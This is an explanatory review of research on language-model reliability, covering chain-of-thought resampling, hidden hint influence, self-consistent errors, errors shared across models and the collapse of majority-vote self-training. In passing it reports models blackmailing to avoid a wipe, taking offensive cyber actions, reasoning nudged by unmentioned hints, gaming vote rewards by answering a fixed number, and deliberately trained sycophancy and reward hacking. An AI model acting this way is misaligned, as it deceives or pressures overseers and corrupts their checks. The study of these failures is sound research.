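For leading models, such tests usually involve editing the prompt or transcript, because outsiders can't read the full chain of thought or restart it partway through. In its review of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, which is evidence against the idea that it acted only because it thought nothing was real. Anthropic has also built CHIVE, a program that makes such edits automatically, and judges an explanation by whether it helps to predict what the model does after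 an edit. Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing the behaviour seen in the original blackmail tests, so the 86% for Claude Opus 4.1 shouldn't be taken as a guide to its current models.

### An influence the model never mentions

Resampling can also reveal an influence that the chain of thought doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

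They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the chain and drew 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

As Macar and colleagues pasted in more of the chain of thought, the model gave the hinted answer more often, even though it could no longer see the hint. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning" because the hint seems to influence many small decisions, such as whether to go back and check something. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. If this account is right, someone who searches the chain for a false statement may not find one.

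Some of this rise would probably have happened without a hint. All 40 chains ended in the hinted answer, and a model is more likely to reach a chain's answer when it continues from more of that chain. Du and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mathematics problems with no hints. When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned its way to a wrong answer, that answer's probability climbed gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. Researchers could isolate the hint's contribution by pasting in chains that had reached the same wrong answers without a hint.

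In another experiment, Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt while they resampled. They asked Qwen3-1.7B whether a story's author was in the wrong, with and without a hint that the author wasn't. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the final answer in 58% of responses without the hint but only 15% with it, apparently because the hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. A hint's influence may therefore look like an immediate decision if the hint stays in the prompt during resampling, and like a gradual drift if it is removed.

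### Following the whole answer distribution

Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, record the probability of every answer at regular points along a chain. After the first $k$ tokens of a chain $c$, they draw continuations, and the share that end in answer $a$ estimates

$$p_k(a) = p(a \mid x, c_1, \ldots, c_k),$$

where $x$ is the question. The sequence $p_0, p_1, \ldots, p_K$ is the chain's answer-distribution trajectory.

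In one of their examples, 12 starts as the most probable answer and 18 later overtakes it. Entropy alone could miss this. A distribution with 80% on 12 and 20% on 18 has an entropy of 0.50 nats, and so does one with the percentages swapped. The researchers therefore describe each trajectory in four ways:

- *Exploration*: the effective number of answers still in contention.
- *Revision*: how often the leading answer changes, and whether earlier leaders return.
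- *Motion*: how much probability moves between answers.
- *Commitment*: how early one answer gains a large lead that it never loses.

Trajectories also distinguish wrong answers that otherwise look the same. The right answer may never have been the most likely one, or it may have been the most likely until further reasoning led the model away from it. It may even still be the most likely at the end of the chain, in which case the response was wrong only because sampling happened to pick a less likely answer.

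Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested sixteen open models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters on mathematics and science questions. Models with similar accuracy often differed in how they went wrong. On every measure, the largest source of variation was between individual chains from the same model on the same set of questions. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the researchers drew only 16 continuations at each point. If two answers each had a true share of 50% throughout, their estimated shares would still move by about 14 percentage points from one point to the next, and the apparent leader would keep changing. The researchers say it is still unclear whether trajectories bring practical gains, for example in predicting errors.

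Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning often moves from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping at that step shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of performance. They measured the answer's probability at the end of each step instead of resampling. Their method might register a decision only after the model has finished the calculation, whereas resampling would detect it when the model chose its plan, as with sentence 13 in the binary problem.

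### Deciding which sentences are similar

Importance and resilience both depend on a program that checks whether two sentences mean the same thing. The program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. The result can be wrong when a small change in wording reverses the meaning, as in "Kyle will cancel the wipe" and "Kyle won't cancel the wipe".

The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Both studies use the median similarity in their data, which was 0.8 in *Thought Anchors*. A median splits the pairs in half regardless of where the meaning really changes. With a lower cut-off, more sentences would count as repeats, so ideas would look more resilient and fewer continuations would remain for calculating importance. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with few dissimilar replacements, for instance fewer than ten. Such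 a shortage is most likely where the context nearly determines what the model writes next.

### Selecting chains by their outcome

All 80 chains in the blackmail experiment ended in blackmail, so they can show what mattered in chains of that kind, but not how often the models resort to blackmail. They also exclude any chain in which a model wrote about its survival and then accepted the wipe. Such chains would be useful evidence about whether sentences about survival matter.

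*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) shows how selection can distort an estimate. One part of the study resampled a set that deliberately included all ten of the 367 problems on which overthinking had led to a wrong answer. Such problems were about 4.6 times as common in this set as in the full collection. Correcting for this lowered the estimated rate of these errors from 4.7% to 3.2%, with an uncertainty range of 1.0% to 6.4%.

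Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. They drew 500 chains for each version of each résumé, without selecting them by outcome, then resampled once from every sentence and pooled sentences with similar meanings. The line "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points.

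However, they kept only eight prompts for this experiment, chosen because the model's decisions on them varied. Resampling needs that variation, because if Qwen3-8B had rejected a candidate in every continuation from every point, each sentence would have had a measured effect of zero, and the experiment would not have shown why the model rejected the candidate.

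## Why can a model give the same wrong answer every time?

A model repeats a wrong answer when it gives that answer a probability close to one. Drawing more samples doesn't expose the mistake, because every sample comes from the same probabilities, and those probabilities could be exactly the same if the answer were true. Across many questions, agreement between samples can still be evidence that the answers are true. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model repeats its errors, which a user can't learn from the samples.

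### The same distribution, a different truth

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.99 when asked for the capital of Australia. If the Australian parliament moved the capital to Sydney tomorrow and nobody updated the model, it would still answer "Canberra" with probability 0.99. The answer would then be wrong, but ten samples would look the same as they did before the move.

The same holds for any score $f$ that someone computes from the output distribution alone, such as the winning answer's share of the votes or the semantic entropy. If the distribution is $p_1$ in one situation and $p_2$ in the other, then

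$$p_1 = p_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(p_1) = f(p_2).$$

No such score can separate the two situations, because both produce the same distribution and drawing more samples only estimates that distribution more precisely. In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein compares checking a memory against itself to buying several copies of the same morning newspaper to make sure its contents are true.

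In the Canberra example the whole network is the same on both days, so reading its hidden states wouldn't help detect the error either. Only outside information, such as a news report, could. Detection is easier when a model gives the same answer ten times to each of two different questions and is right on one but wrong on the other. The agreement is identical, but the hidden states might differ, and a detector that reads them might be able to use that difference.

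### What makes agreement track the truth

The argument rules out a guarantee, but agreement can still be correlated with truth. Call the model "right" on a question if its most common answer is correct. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

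Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and its samples all agree on 80% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. A unanimous answer is then right 86% of the time. If its samples agreed on 60% of the questions it gets wrong, that figure would fall to 67%. On a harder set, where the model is right on only 20% of questions, a unanimous answer would be right half the time at the original agreement rates.

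In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) and 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model without a separate reasoning mode. The rank correlation between agreement among the samples and a correct majority answer was always positive. It was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but only 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. We'd expect this difference if wrong answers scatter more when there are more of them to choose from.

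The largest model was the most consistent and had the weakest correlation on both benchmarks. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. When GPT-4.1-mini was prompted to reason first, the majority answer was wrong in 28% of the results with the same level of agreement.

Ding also ran a small check on newer Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Its majority answer was right on only 58% of the questions overall, which is low for a leading model, so the set-up may have lowered its accuracy.

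Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority choice had the same content in every ordering on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. A model can pick "C" in nearly every draw partly because of that option's position. Ding also warns that a minority of the GPQA questions look ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, so a few of the repeated "errors" may be correct.

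### How often models repeat an error

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the term "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that a model keeps repeating. They first check the model's greedy answer. If it is wrong, they sample 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and compare the meanings with the two-way entailment test used in semantic entropy. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

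When all 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 match, the 95% lower bound on that answer's probability is 0.82. If there were only two possible answers of one token each, a probability of 0.82 at that temperature would correspond to 0.68 at a temperature of 1. Some of these errors would therefore vary at a temperature of 1. The label is also noisy, because an answer with a probability of 0.95 would match in all 15 draws, and so get the label, only 46% of the time.

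Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine open models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). They used questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. The researchers don't establish why, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from the later, supervised stage of training as possible causes of self-consistent errors.

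Despite this trend, agreement between a model's sampled answers can become better evidence that the answer is right as models grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model makes 10 self-consistent and 40 inconsistent errors on 100 questions, while a large model makes 10 of each. If the small model is consistently right on 30 questions and the large one on 70, an agreed answer is right 75% of the time for the small model and 88% for the large one. But self-consistent errors rise from a fifth of all errors to half, so a detector that relies on disagreement misses a larger share of the large model's errors.

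### What the detectors missed

Tan and colleagues compared detectors on two test sets for each model and dataset. One mixed right answers with self-consistent errors, and the other mixed right answers with the same number of inconsistent errors. The table gives the range of AUROC over both datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | What it reads | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
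|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten samples over meanings | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on the answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, tested on a new dataset | The model's hidden state | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, tested on the same dataset | The model's hidden state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

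Semantic entropy's low AUROC on self-consistent errors follows partly from how those errors are defined. The researchers selected them because all the samples agreed, so nearly all of them should have an entropy of zero, and no right answer can have a lower entropy. If every error and 90% of the right answers have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45. The selection also raises semantic entropy's AUROC on the remaining errors, because it removes the errors that the method can't find.

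This matters more in practice if self-consistent errors are common. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. If the correct answers used for comparison are similar in both cases, its AUROC on a mix of the two error types is the average of these scores, weighted by each type's share of the errors. It would be about 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent, and 0.67 if half were.

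Token probability also does worse partly by construction, since an answer that a model repeats 15 times usually has a high probability. The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative, because these detectors don't measure agreement, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors. For P(True), the model judges a single answer without the other samples in its prompt. A model that is consistently wrong about a fact is apparently also worse at recognising the mistake when asked.

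The probes, which the researchers trained on answers known to be right or wrong, performed best. Hidden states therefore carry some information about these errors that the sampled answers lack, though the probes were less accurate on a dataset they weren't trained on.

### A probe on a second model

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to have a second model, the verifier, read the question and the first model's answer. One probe scores the first model's hidden state, $s^{M}$, and another scores the verifier's, $s^{V}$. The final score combines them:

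$$s = (1-\lambda)\, s^{M} + \lambda\, s^{V},$$

where the researchers choose $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on a separate set of validation questions. The verifier only has to read the answer once, which is much cheaper than generating its own samples. On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 on the dataset used for training, and from 0.75 to 0.83 on a new one.

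Larger verifiers helped more. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to about 0.84 or 0.85 with verifiers of 3 billion parameters, and to 0.87 or 0.88 with verifiers of 70 billion or more. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best value of $\lambda$ was 1, which gives no weight to the first model's hidden state. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model having learned more facts.

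The researchers instead expected the method to work because models seldom share self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This figure probably understates how often two models share a mistake. The Llama model has five times as many parameters, so it may get many of these questions right, and an error counts as shared only if Llama repeats it in every sample.

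### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Studies from 2026 find more overlap. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected five answers per question from 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they considered every pairing of answers in which at least one was wrong, and measured how often both were wrong in the same way. They compared this rate with the rate expected by chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how likely each question is to lead models to the same wrong answer.

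Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most patterns in common and 0.086 for those with the least. They measured these patterns by how much space they saved by compressing two models' responses together, after allowing for which characters the models used. Their estimate of chance already includes mistakes that most models make, so these figures leave out part of the overlap.

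*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested the most recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, by having them judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using leading models from different companies made little difference to the correlation, which was 0.42 between them and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one.

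Wrong reference labels could explain some of these shared errors. When a label is wrong, every model that judges the pair correctly appears to make the same error. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the models' real mistakes were independent, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% would still show an error correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among small models, but those models were right only about 63% of the time, so most of their apparent errors were real. The researchers say their experiment doesn't identify why leading models share errors.

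Different models also often choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. With Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which was not statistically significant.

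Models can also give the same answer because they favour the same answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that these preferences explained the largest pattern in 24 models' errors apart from overall skill, but this result depended on one very small model. Ding's estimate of chance accounts for letter preferences, but the 87% from the Colombian test is a raw rate that does not.

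*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines models' rough numerical estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of two draws correlated at 0.906 when both came from the same model and at 0.591 when they came from different models. Thirty draws are therefore worth about 1.1 independent draws if they all come from one model, and about 1.65 if each comes from a different model.

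In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of this correlation doesn't reflect a shared fault, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

None of these studies repeats Tan and colleagues' measurement, so they don't show that the overlap has grown since 2025, but they do suggest that 9.6% is too low as a general estimate. A second model's answer is usually better evidence than another answer from the first model, but agreement between two leading models is much less convincing than agreement between two independent experts.

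### False claims that follow earlier ones

In a long response, a model can assign a high probability to a false claim because of something it has already written. Suppose it wrongly writes in a biography that a chemist trained as a surgeon. The next sentence may name the hospital where she trained, and the model may put most of its probability on a single hospital.

The preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied such sequences in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A Claude model with web search labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. In responses that contained both kinds, the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the largest model, the ratio was 1.71. The larger models made fewer unsupported claims, but these were more likely to come in runs.

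Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first unsupported claim in a response. These later claims were nearly four times as common (10,900 versus 2,858). If a detector misses them because their entropy is low, it misses most of the unsupported claims in these responses.

Chakrabarti explains this by comparing the model with a larger reference model. For a possible next token $v$, let $\delta(v) = \ln p_M(v) - \ln p_O(v)$, where $p_M$ is the model's probability and $p_O$ the reference model's. Averaged over tokens drawn from the model, the squared difference is

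$$E[\delta^2] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

Both terms depend on $p_O$, so nobody can calculate them from $p_M$ alone. This is the identical-distribution argument again, with a larger model used in place of the truth. Chakrabarti finds that after the first false claim, the model's own uncertainty returns to normal within about a token, while the variance term takes several times longer to fade.

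The way Chakrabarti adapted the entropy score makes his result weaker evidence for this account than it looks. He took 25 fresh responses to the original prompt and sorted them by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The entropy is zero if all 25 repeat the claim, but also if none of them mentions the subject. For example, responses that never call the chemist a surgeon are unlikely to mention her hospital. The fresh responses also don't contain the earlier false claim, so they can't show how confident the model is after making it. Farquhar and colleagues' method of asking direct questions about each claim would at least avoid counting responses that don't mention a claim as agreeing with it.

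Chakrabarti also reports these scores only for unsupported claims. If entropy falls just as much for supported claims later in a response, the detector might separate true claims from false ones as well as before. The result is a reason for caution in using this form of semantic entropy on long responses, but it doesn't show that the models would repeat the same false claims if they answered again from the start.

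### Consistent models and medical mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, presented at ICML, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) found that the more consistent models made more mistakes in one medical test. This matters because developers might reasonably prefer the more consistent of two models. The paper uses "consistency" to mean that a model endorses its own work, which is different from giving the same answer in repeated samples. In one of the paper's tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to solve it.

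One study tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and measured how often each reproduced known mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Each 0.1 increase in the consistency score (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was associated with about 12% higher odds of a mistake, after adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions.

This pattern held only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept ($p = 0.66$). The comparison therefore rests on ten models, which differ in many other ways that could explain the result. A general tendency to answer "yes" would also raise some of the consistency scores, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say that separating this tendency from consistency needs more work.

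Much of the link came from one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges its own work. The doctors' list includes similar failures, such as broadly correct advice that omits a safety warning. A model that accepts incomplete explanations may be more likely to give such advice, and its approval of its own answer would not alert anyone to the missing warning.

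## Is agreement still evidence after a model has been trained to agree with itself?

Agreement between samples is useful evidence of correctness when right answers are more stable than wrong ones. Training that rewards agreement regardless of truth makes wrong answers stable too, so agreement becomes weaker evidence. In several experiments, such training first raised accuracy, but in some of them accuracy later collapsed. Training can have these effects even if neither the model nor its developer intends to mislead anyone.

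### Turning the vote into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. For mathematics problems, the reward usually comes from an answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the key with the model's own most common answer. At each training step, their program draws 32 responses to each of 16 questions. A response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer to its question and 0 if it doesn't.

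Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" with probability 0.55 and "Canberra" with probability 0.45. Of twenty responses, 11 might be "Sydney" and 9 "Canberra". Because "Sydney" is the majority answer, each "Sydney" response gets a reward of 1 and each "Canberra" response gets 0. The average reward is 0.55, so every "Sydney" response has an above-average reward and every "Canberra" response has a below-average one.

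To see the size of the effect, imagine that training adjusts the logits of the two answers directly. If answer $a$ has probability $p_a$ and reward $r_a$, the average reward is $\bar{r}$ and the step size is $\eta$, a standard update changes the answer's logit by

$$\Delta z_a = \eta\, p_a\,(r_a - \bar{r}).$$

With a step size of 1, Sydney's logit rises by 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25, and Canberra's falls by the same amount, so Sydney's probability rises from 0.55 to 0.67. If later samples also match the model's probabilities, it reaches 0.94 after ten updates. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes weights that all questions share, but the calculation does not depend on which city is the capital.

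For one question considered alone, the formula implies that if the vote always finds the mode, each update raises the mode's logit and lowers every other answer's. The mode's probability therefore approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. Luck also matters in a near-tie, because with 32 draws Canberra would win the first vote about 29% of the time, and a few early wins could make it the mode.

Training normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which in theory keeps the winning answer's probability below 1. Shafayat and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001, so it restrains training very little. If the winning answer stays the same, the ideal solution under that penalty multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{1000}$.

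### Accuracy rises at first

Shafayat and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics. They used three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and about 17,400 from DAPO, a harder collection. They then tested the model on competition problems it hadn't trained on.

With the MATH and AIME training sets, the voting reward worked about as well as an answer key. With DAPO, the two performed similarly at first, but accuracy with the voting reward peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three quarters of the accuracy eventually reached with the key. At its best, the voting reward roughly doubled the model's original accuracy with all three training sets.

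A model can improve this way because its vote is often more accurate than a single response. When the right answer is the model's most likely one, the vote usually picks it, and training then makes the model give it more often. What the model learns on such questions can also help it on others. If a wrong answer is the most likely, the same training usually makes the model repeat that error more often.

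A model's starting ability therefore matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tried voting rewards on several Qwen and Llama models. Only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model kept its gains. A small Llama model also improved with voting rewards when the researchers first trained it on more mathematical text and on written-out reasoning. Training on written-out reasoning alone helped, but the combination worked best.

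### Then the answers collapse

After peaking on DAPO, the model's accuracy fell sharply just as its reward jumped. By step 1,200, it was answering 1 to every question, surrounded by incoherent text. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal solution to the task they set, since a model that gives every question the same answer always agrees with itself. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and the first model collapsed on MATH when training continued beyond two passes through the problems.

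The incoherent text was close to random, so a measure that counts distinct strings would have rated this model as highly varied, even though its answer distribution had shrunk to a single answer.

Rahman and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. The model improved at first but got worse after about 500 steps. At step 846, it gave 0 as its final answer to a question about preparing a sugar solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel, even though its reasoning had reached the right results, 68.4 grams of sugar and the correct formula for the speed. All the responses agreed on 0, so they earned the full reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that a model could fool a majority vote by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

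In this example the model could evidently still work out the answer, but its last line, the only part that affected the reward, no longer depended on the work above it.

### What agreement is worth afterwards

A user can catch a model that answers 0 to everything by asking it two unrelated questions. A model that has learned to give a different fixed answer to each question, some right and some wrong, is much harder to catch.

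Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without an answer key and then tested it on the same problems. The model ended up with a single answer to nearly every problem, yet its accuracy didn't collapse. The researchers suggest that the model soon settles on an answer to each problem because there are so few. All its responses to a problem then get the same reward, so none is above average and the training signal disappears.

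Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, tracked agreement during a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. Agreement quickly reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Voting rewards raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 7.5% to 22.1%, but nearly four in five responses were still wrong. With an answer key, accuracy reached 62.7%. That comparison overstates the key's advantage, because the model was learning the answers to the problems it would be tested on.

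Bayes' rule shows how training can raise accuracy while making agreement less informative. The first row of the table describes the hypothetical model from the section on repeated errors, which was right on 60% of questions. The numbers in the other two rows are also invented.

| Model | Questions it gets right | Unanimous when right | Unanimous when wrong | Unanimous answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
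| Before training | 60% | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| After voting rewards | 65% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| After an answer key | 80% | 95% | 50% | 88% |

After training with voting rewards, the model is right slightly more often, but its unanimous answers are no longer more likely to be right than its other answers. Someone who trusted unanimous answers as much as before would be badly overconfident.

Training with the answer key also makes wrong answers more stable in this example. Unanimity was four times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one before training, and only 1.9 times as likely afterwards. Unanimous answers are still more reliable than before, because the model is right more often.

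Agreement loses value as evidence to the extent that training selected for it independently of truth. Training that rewards answers for matching a majority vote would have rewarded the same agreement if the answer had been false, while training against a correct answer key would not. Sampling can't reveal which kind of training produced the agreement. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) say more broadly, in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that training signals become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

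### Ways to delay the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Stopping early.* They set aside 1% of DAPO with its answer key and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same time.
- *Fixing the votes.* They took the votes from the original model and used them as labels throughout training. This was more stable and worked about as well as updating the votes.
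- *Using easier problems.* They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, and the model didn't collapse during three passes. They could choose these problems without an answer key, by taking those on which the original model agreed with itself most.

Early stopping works by using a little outside information about which answers are correct. The other two remedies keep the model from drifting towards giving every question the same answer, but neither corrects answers where the original majority was wrong. With easier problems, the reward quickly reached about 0.9, so the model may have avoided collapse partly because it had little more reward to gain.

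A few wrong labels may do less damage than expected. Rahman and colleagues replaced part of an answer key with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, presumably because practice at reasoning helped even when the label was wrong. Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong. In mathematics, though, Llama's reward during training rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones. It was learning to give whatever answer the label specified, so its increasing agreement with the labels was not evidence of increasing knowledge.

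Another approach rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that in correct chains of thought, the model tends to favour the final answer early and consistently, while in incorrect chains its preference changes more. They built a reward from this pattern and added a bonus for exploring less likely steps. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% using a voting reward and 67.4% using a standard training algorithm with an answer key.

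The lead over the voting reward is two problems out of 500, so the result doesn't establish that this reward is better. The reward should be harder to exploit by writing "0", but it still comes entirely from the model. If a misconception leads every chain towards the same wrong answer from the start, those chains will look steady too.

### Consistency training and unwanted behaviour

Majority-vote rewards belong to a family of methods called consistency training, which teach a model to behave alike across samples, prompts or formats. There is a good case for these methods, because they need few or no human labels and some inconsistencies are clearly faults. For example, if a model works out a sum correctly but changes its answer when the user suggests a wrong one, its answer to the neutral question is a sensible training target. Comparing the two prompts can expose a weakness that repeated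 samples from one prompt would miss.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether this kind of training is safe to treat as harmless. The two researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and deliberately trained faults into them. They produced 108 altered models, each with one of four faults:

- *Sycophancy*: confirming a user's wrong answer, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8.
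- *Reward hacking*: exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
- *Emergent misalignment*: broadly harmful behaviour that develops after training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlations*: relying on irrelevant cues, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambiance.

They then applied seven consistency methods. Some generate several responses and train the model on the one it is most confident in or the one a ranking model ranks highest. One keeps a response only if it matches the model's answer in another format. Others have the model revise or grade its own work, or train it to ignore a misleading remark in the prompt.

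The effect depended on the fault. The two methods that most often reduced reward hacking did so in 80% of runs, and the two that most often reduced emergent misalignment did so in 74% to 76%. Spurious correlations changed little. Every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs. These figures count runs, so a slight reduction counts as much as eliminating the fault.

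Africa and Mani had expected consistency training to suppress faults that appear erratically and strengthen those that are stable. A majority vote over three responses shows why this is plausible. A fault in 20% of a model's responses wins the vote only about 10% of the time, but a fault in 60% of responses wins about 65% of the time. Africa and Mani prove that methods that pick the highest-scoring response strengthen a fault if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show it, and weaken it if they are less likely to.

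In further tests, the researchers found that much of the reduction in the erratic faults also occurred when they trained a model on its own responses without selecting among them, so agreement can't explain most of the reduction. Selection and revision did contribute to the rise in sycophancy. Most of the seven methods don't use a majority vote, so the study is only indirect evidence about voting rewards. It does show that a developer can't assume a model's behaviour is good because it is stable.

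### Narrowing without a reward for agreement

Post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, can narrow a model's answers even if nobody rewards agreement. An answer key has one accepted answer per question, so a model that learns from it should become more consistent. In the experiment by Yang, Xia and colleagues, agreement rose during training with the answer key, but much more slowly than during training with the vote.

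Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, note that when models are trained to follow instructions, their answers may vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain. In their test, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct produced ten identical outputs for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. They don't compare this with results from the same model before instruction training, so the figure doesn't show how much of the repetition that training caused.

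Training doesn't always narrow a model's responses, and variety isn't always a good sign. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with an answer key, Llama's responses remained more varied in meaning than Qwen's. But Llama improved less on new problems, and its reasoning often didn't support its correct answers.

It is hard to say how far this applies to the leading models of 2026. Africa and Mani report that developers of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 have trained models on selected samples of the models' own output. Whether that weakens agreement as evidence depends on whether the developers selected samples by an outside standard, such as code passing a test, or by how common an answer was. In Ding's small check, samples from Claude Opus 4.7 often agreed on wrong answers. Post-training that narrows the output distribution could produce this pattern, but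 so could errors learned much earlier.

### Training a model to vary its answers

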